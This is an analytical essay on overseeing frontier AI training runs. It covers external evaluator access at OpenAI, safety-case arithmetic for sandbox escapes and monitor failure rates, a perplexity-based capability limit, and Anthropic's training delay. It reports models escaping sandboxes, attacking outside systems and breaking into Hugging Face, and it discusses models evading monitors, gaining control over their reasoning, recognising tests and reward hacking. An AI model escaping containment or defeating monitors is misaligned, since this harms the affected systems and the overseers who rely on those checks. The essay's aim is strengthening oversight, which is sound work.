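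Outsiders can now see more than they could in August. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they will get some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on the assessment. These can include partly trained models, source code, training data and interviews with staff. Goodfire will use interpretability to monitor and debug training runs. Apollo, which had only three days with Astra before its release, will have six people inside the company for four months. It will assess four claims:

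- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

A safety case has to establish claims like these, and Apollo will publish two reports on them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. To publish something it learned from a conversation with an employee, Apollo must either confirm it independently or get OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI won't attest to it, Apollo can tell readers so. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. Apollo's role is to assess and report, so OpenAI still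 decides whether a run continues.

### What engineers measure in aircraft and reactors

Safety cases come from industries in which a failure can kill many people, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI companies make safety cases before developing a model as well as before deploying it, and counted training as part of development.

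An aircraft manufacturer cannot use test flights to show that catastrophic failures happen less than once in a billion flight hours. It would need about three billion hours without a failure, which would take a single aircraft some 340,000 years. Engineers instead break the failure into parts that they can test. Suppose an aircraft has three hydraulic systems and crashes only if all three fail in the same hour. If each fails once in 1,000 hours, independently of the others, all three will fail together once in a billion hours. Engineers can support the one-in-1,000 figure with about 3,000 failure-free hours for each system, or roughly four months of continuous running.

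Nuclear engineers do much the same with sequences of events. Suppose a reactor loses its outside power once in 20 years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start once in 100 tries. Multiplying the three figures gives a complete loss of power once in 200,000 years. The weak point is again the assumption that the failures are independent. If a flood that disables the outside power and both generators comes once in 1,000 years, the true rate is about 200 times higher. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami disabled nearly all the backup generators.

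A developer could make a similar argument about an RL run. The model will rarely try to attack outside systems, the sandbox will stop most attempts, monitors will notice the rest, and staff or software will pause the run before serious harm results. Published evidence exists for each of these steps, but none of it amounts to a failure rate for a training run:

| Claim | Published evidence | What is missing |
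|---|---|---|
| The model will rarely attack outside systems | Astra never took a planted shortcut in OpenAI's tests, but attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 UK simulations | Attempts per million rollouts during training |
| The sandbox will hold | At least one model reached the internet within a month of the August restart | The share of escape attempts that succeed |
| Monitors will notice an escape | They flagged the September breach within 15 minutes | The share of serious breaches that they miss |
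| The run will stop in time | A person began to review the September alert after three minutes | The time from alert to pause, over many alerts |

OpenAI also replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, which would have been early enough to prevent the attack. But the engineers knew about this incident when they built the system, so the replay doesn't measure how well it would detect a new kind of attack.

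The expected number of serious breaches depends heavily on the missing rates. Suppose a run has five million rollouts and the model tries to break out of its sandbox in one of every 100,000, or 50 times in total. If the sandbox stops 99% of these attempts and the monitors stop 90% of the rest in time, there will be an average of one serious breach every 20 runs. If the model instead tries ten times as often, the sandbox stops 90% and the monitors stop half of the rest, there will be an average of 25 serious breaches per run. The published evidence doesn't show which set of figures is closer to the truth.

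Multiplying the failure rates also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. A model capable enough to escape a sandbox may well be able to avoid alarming the monitor too, in which case the same skill would defeat both safeguards.

Developers could gather some of this evidence fairly easily. OpenAI already has its strongest models attack its sandboxes, so it could publish how many attempts they made and how many succeeded. It could also stage break-outs and report how many its monitors missed. Because a model changes with every update, the company would have to repeat these tests during the run and stop relying on old results.

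A model's inclinations are much harder to measure than the reliability of a machine such as a pump, because a model can recognise a test. For now, the most convincing evidence for continuing a run would therefore concern containment and monitoring, which OpenAI says it also relies on during training. That evidence would support only the claim that the company can contain the model while training it. Showing that the finished model is safe to release would need a separate argument.

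### A common limit based on perplexity

A company that made a good safety case would still not know whether its competitors were making one too. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that the leading developers base common limits on perplexity, and OpenAI published figures for its own models over time. Eight days later, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in an OpenAI statement that perplexity was "our closest approximation of model IQ" and suggested using it alongside other evaluations.

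The statement contains two principles. The first is to limit how far superintelligence exceeds people, because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if nobody could understand it. This limit could rise over time. The second is that a company should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The test at the first threshold would mainly be whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

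Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. If the model gave probability p₁ to the token that actually came first, p₂ to the second, and so on for N tokens, then

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N )

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a perplexity of 2. The reported logarithms of perplexity are about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.48 to 2.14, and the typical probability of the right token rose from 40% to 47%. This gain took several years and is small for each token, but it multiplies across tokens, so the newer model gives the correct text of a 100-token passage a probability more than three million times as high.

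Perplexity has advantages for a regulator. It changes smoothly, and a developer can forecast it from smaller models before starting a large pretraining run. It also usually has some room left to fall, whereas a benchmark becomes useless once models get nearly everything right.

Comparing models from different companies is harder, as Pachocki acknowledges in TechCrunch's account. One reason is that developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, so that the sum in the formula is 90 for both, ignoring its sign. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 0.72, a larger gap than the one between GPT-4 and the recent model. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this problem, but developers would still have to use the same text, and a model that had seen the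 text in training would score too well.

InfoCom reports that OpenAI's figures come from the company's internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. Private code has the advantage that rivals are unlikely to have trained on it. An independent body could get the same advantage by keeping its own secret collection of text and running every company's models on it.

A limit defined relative to human ability also requires a way to compare models with people. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, is a poor one. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at this task than even a small version of GPT-3. By this measure, models passed human level long before they could do most human jobs.

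The most serious problem with applying a perplexity limit to RL is that, as Pachocki concedes, perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run raised the model's AIME score fivefold without training it to predict ordinary text any better. A company could pretrain a model to just below the limit and then apply as much RL as it could afford without crossing it.

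Measuring perplexity again after RL wouldn't help, because RL moves a model away from imitating ordinary text. Its perplexity may well rise, making it look less capable when it has become more capable. A perplexity limit therefore constrains pretraining runs directly, but constrains RL only by restricting which base models developers can start from.

The proposal can still be defended. Pachocki worries that better pretraining has made models much more capable without written reasoning, which leaves a monitor with nothing to read. Perplexity probably tracks this ability fairly well, while much of what RL adds appears in the chain of thought, where a monitor might see it. A perplexity limit combined with a monitorability test might therefore restrain the most dangerous part of a model's ability and leave the rest to monitors. But Astra's control over its own reasoning increased during RL, so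 RL can weaken the monitoring this defence depends on. Developers would have to repeat the monitorability test throughout the run, and the rules would need a separate limit on hacking and other dangerous skills that RL can improve while perplexity stays the same.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

A few hours before OpenAI's statement of 30 November, Amodei announced several voluntary steps, which he presents as the start of an attempt to follow his proposed law before it exists. The largest is to delay pretraining Anthropic's next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wants the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft.

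Amodei said that Anthropic's delay was not caused by a safety or security incident or any credible concern about one, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The delay differs in this respect from both of OpenAI's pauses. Anthropic has also moved more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

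Amodei calls six weeks "substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress on such tasks in six weeks as it did in twelve weeks a year earlier. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have regarded the delay as very costly, though they may have been reacting to other news.

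The delay applies to pretraining, so it does not by itself stop Anthropic from running more RL on its existing base models, and reward hacking develops during RL. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The announcement includes no criteria for that decision, so outsiders will be able to see whether Anthropic waited but not whether it should have waited longer.

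Anthropic's 14-day waiting period begins only after training and is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require for a significantly more capable model. If a company produced such a model every four months, a 14-day wait would remove about an eighth of the time in which the newest model could help build the next one, compared with half for a 60-day wait and three-quarters for a 90-day wait. A two-week trial will hardly slow researchers down, though it may show whether they can work under such a rule.

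Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of a finished model, and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that it has paused the general release of new advanced models. These steps limit who can use a model but don't determine how the company trains the next one.

### What the law requires before training

Existing law mostly applies to models that companies have released. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act, applies its risk assessments to models OpenAI has deployed externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. Such risks exist during training, as events in July and September showed, but having to assess them is a much weaker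 requirement than having to prove that a run is safe enough to continue.

The AI Act contains one duty that can begin during training. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10²⁵ operations, which it can often know before the run ends. The developer doesn't have to wait for permission to continue the run. OpenAI's rule about safeguards for Critical models in development covers training directly, but it began as a voluntary commitment.

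California's SB 53 might make such commitments binding, because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety commitments. OpenAI disputed this, and a violation could lead to millions of dollars in fines (Fortune, 2026). The dispute was about a release, but the same reasoning could apply to a promise about training. The law also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague or leave them out of the framework.

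A court could require more than the statutes do. After OpenAI disclosed its summer incidents, Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. Mowshowitz doesn't know whether the case has merit, and some commentators expect it to fail on free-speech grounds. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on industry-wide policies.

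Amodei's proposed law would create the missing duty by requiring companies to assess safety, alignment and security before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. It would also allow for "blocking the training or deployment" of a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. To stop an RL run partway, a regulator would need to know during the run that the model had crossed a threshold. Perplexity alone would not reveal this, so the law would also have to require capability tests at set points during the run and give someone outside the company access to the results.
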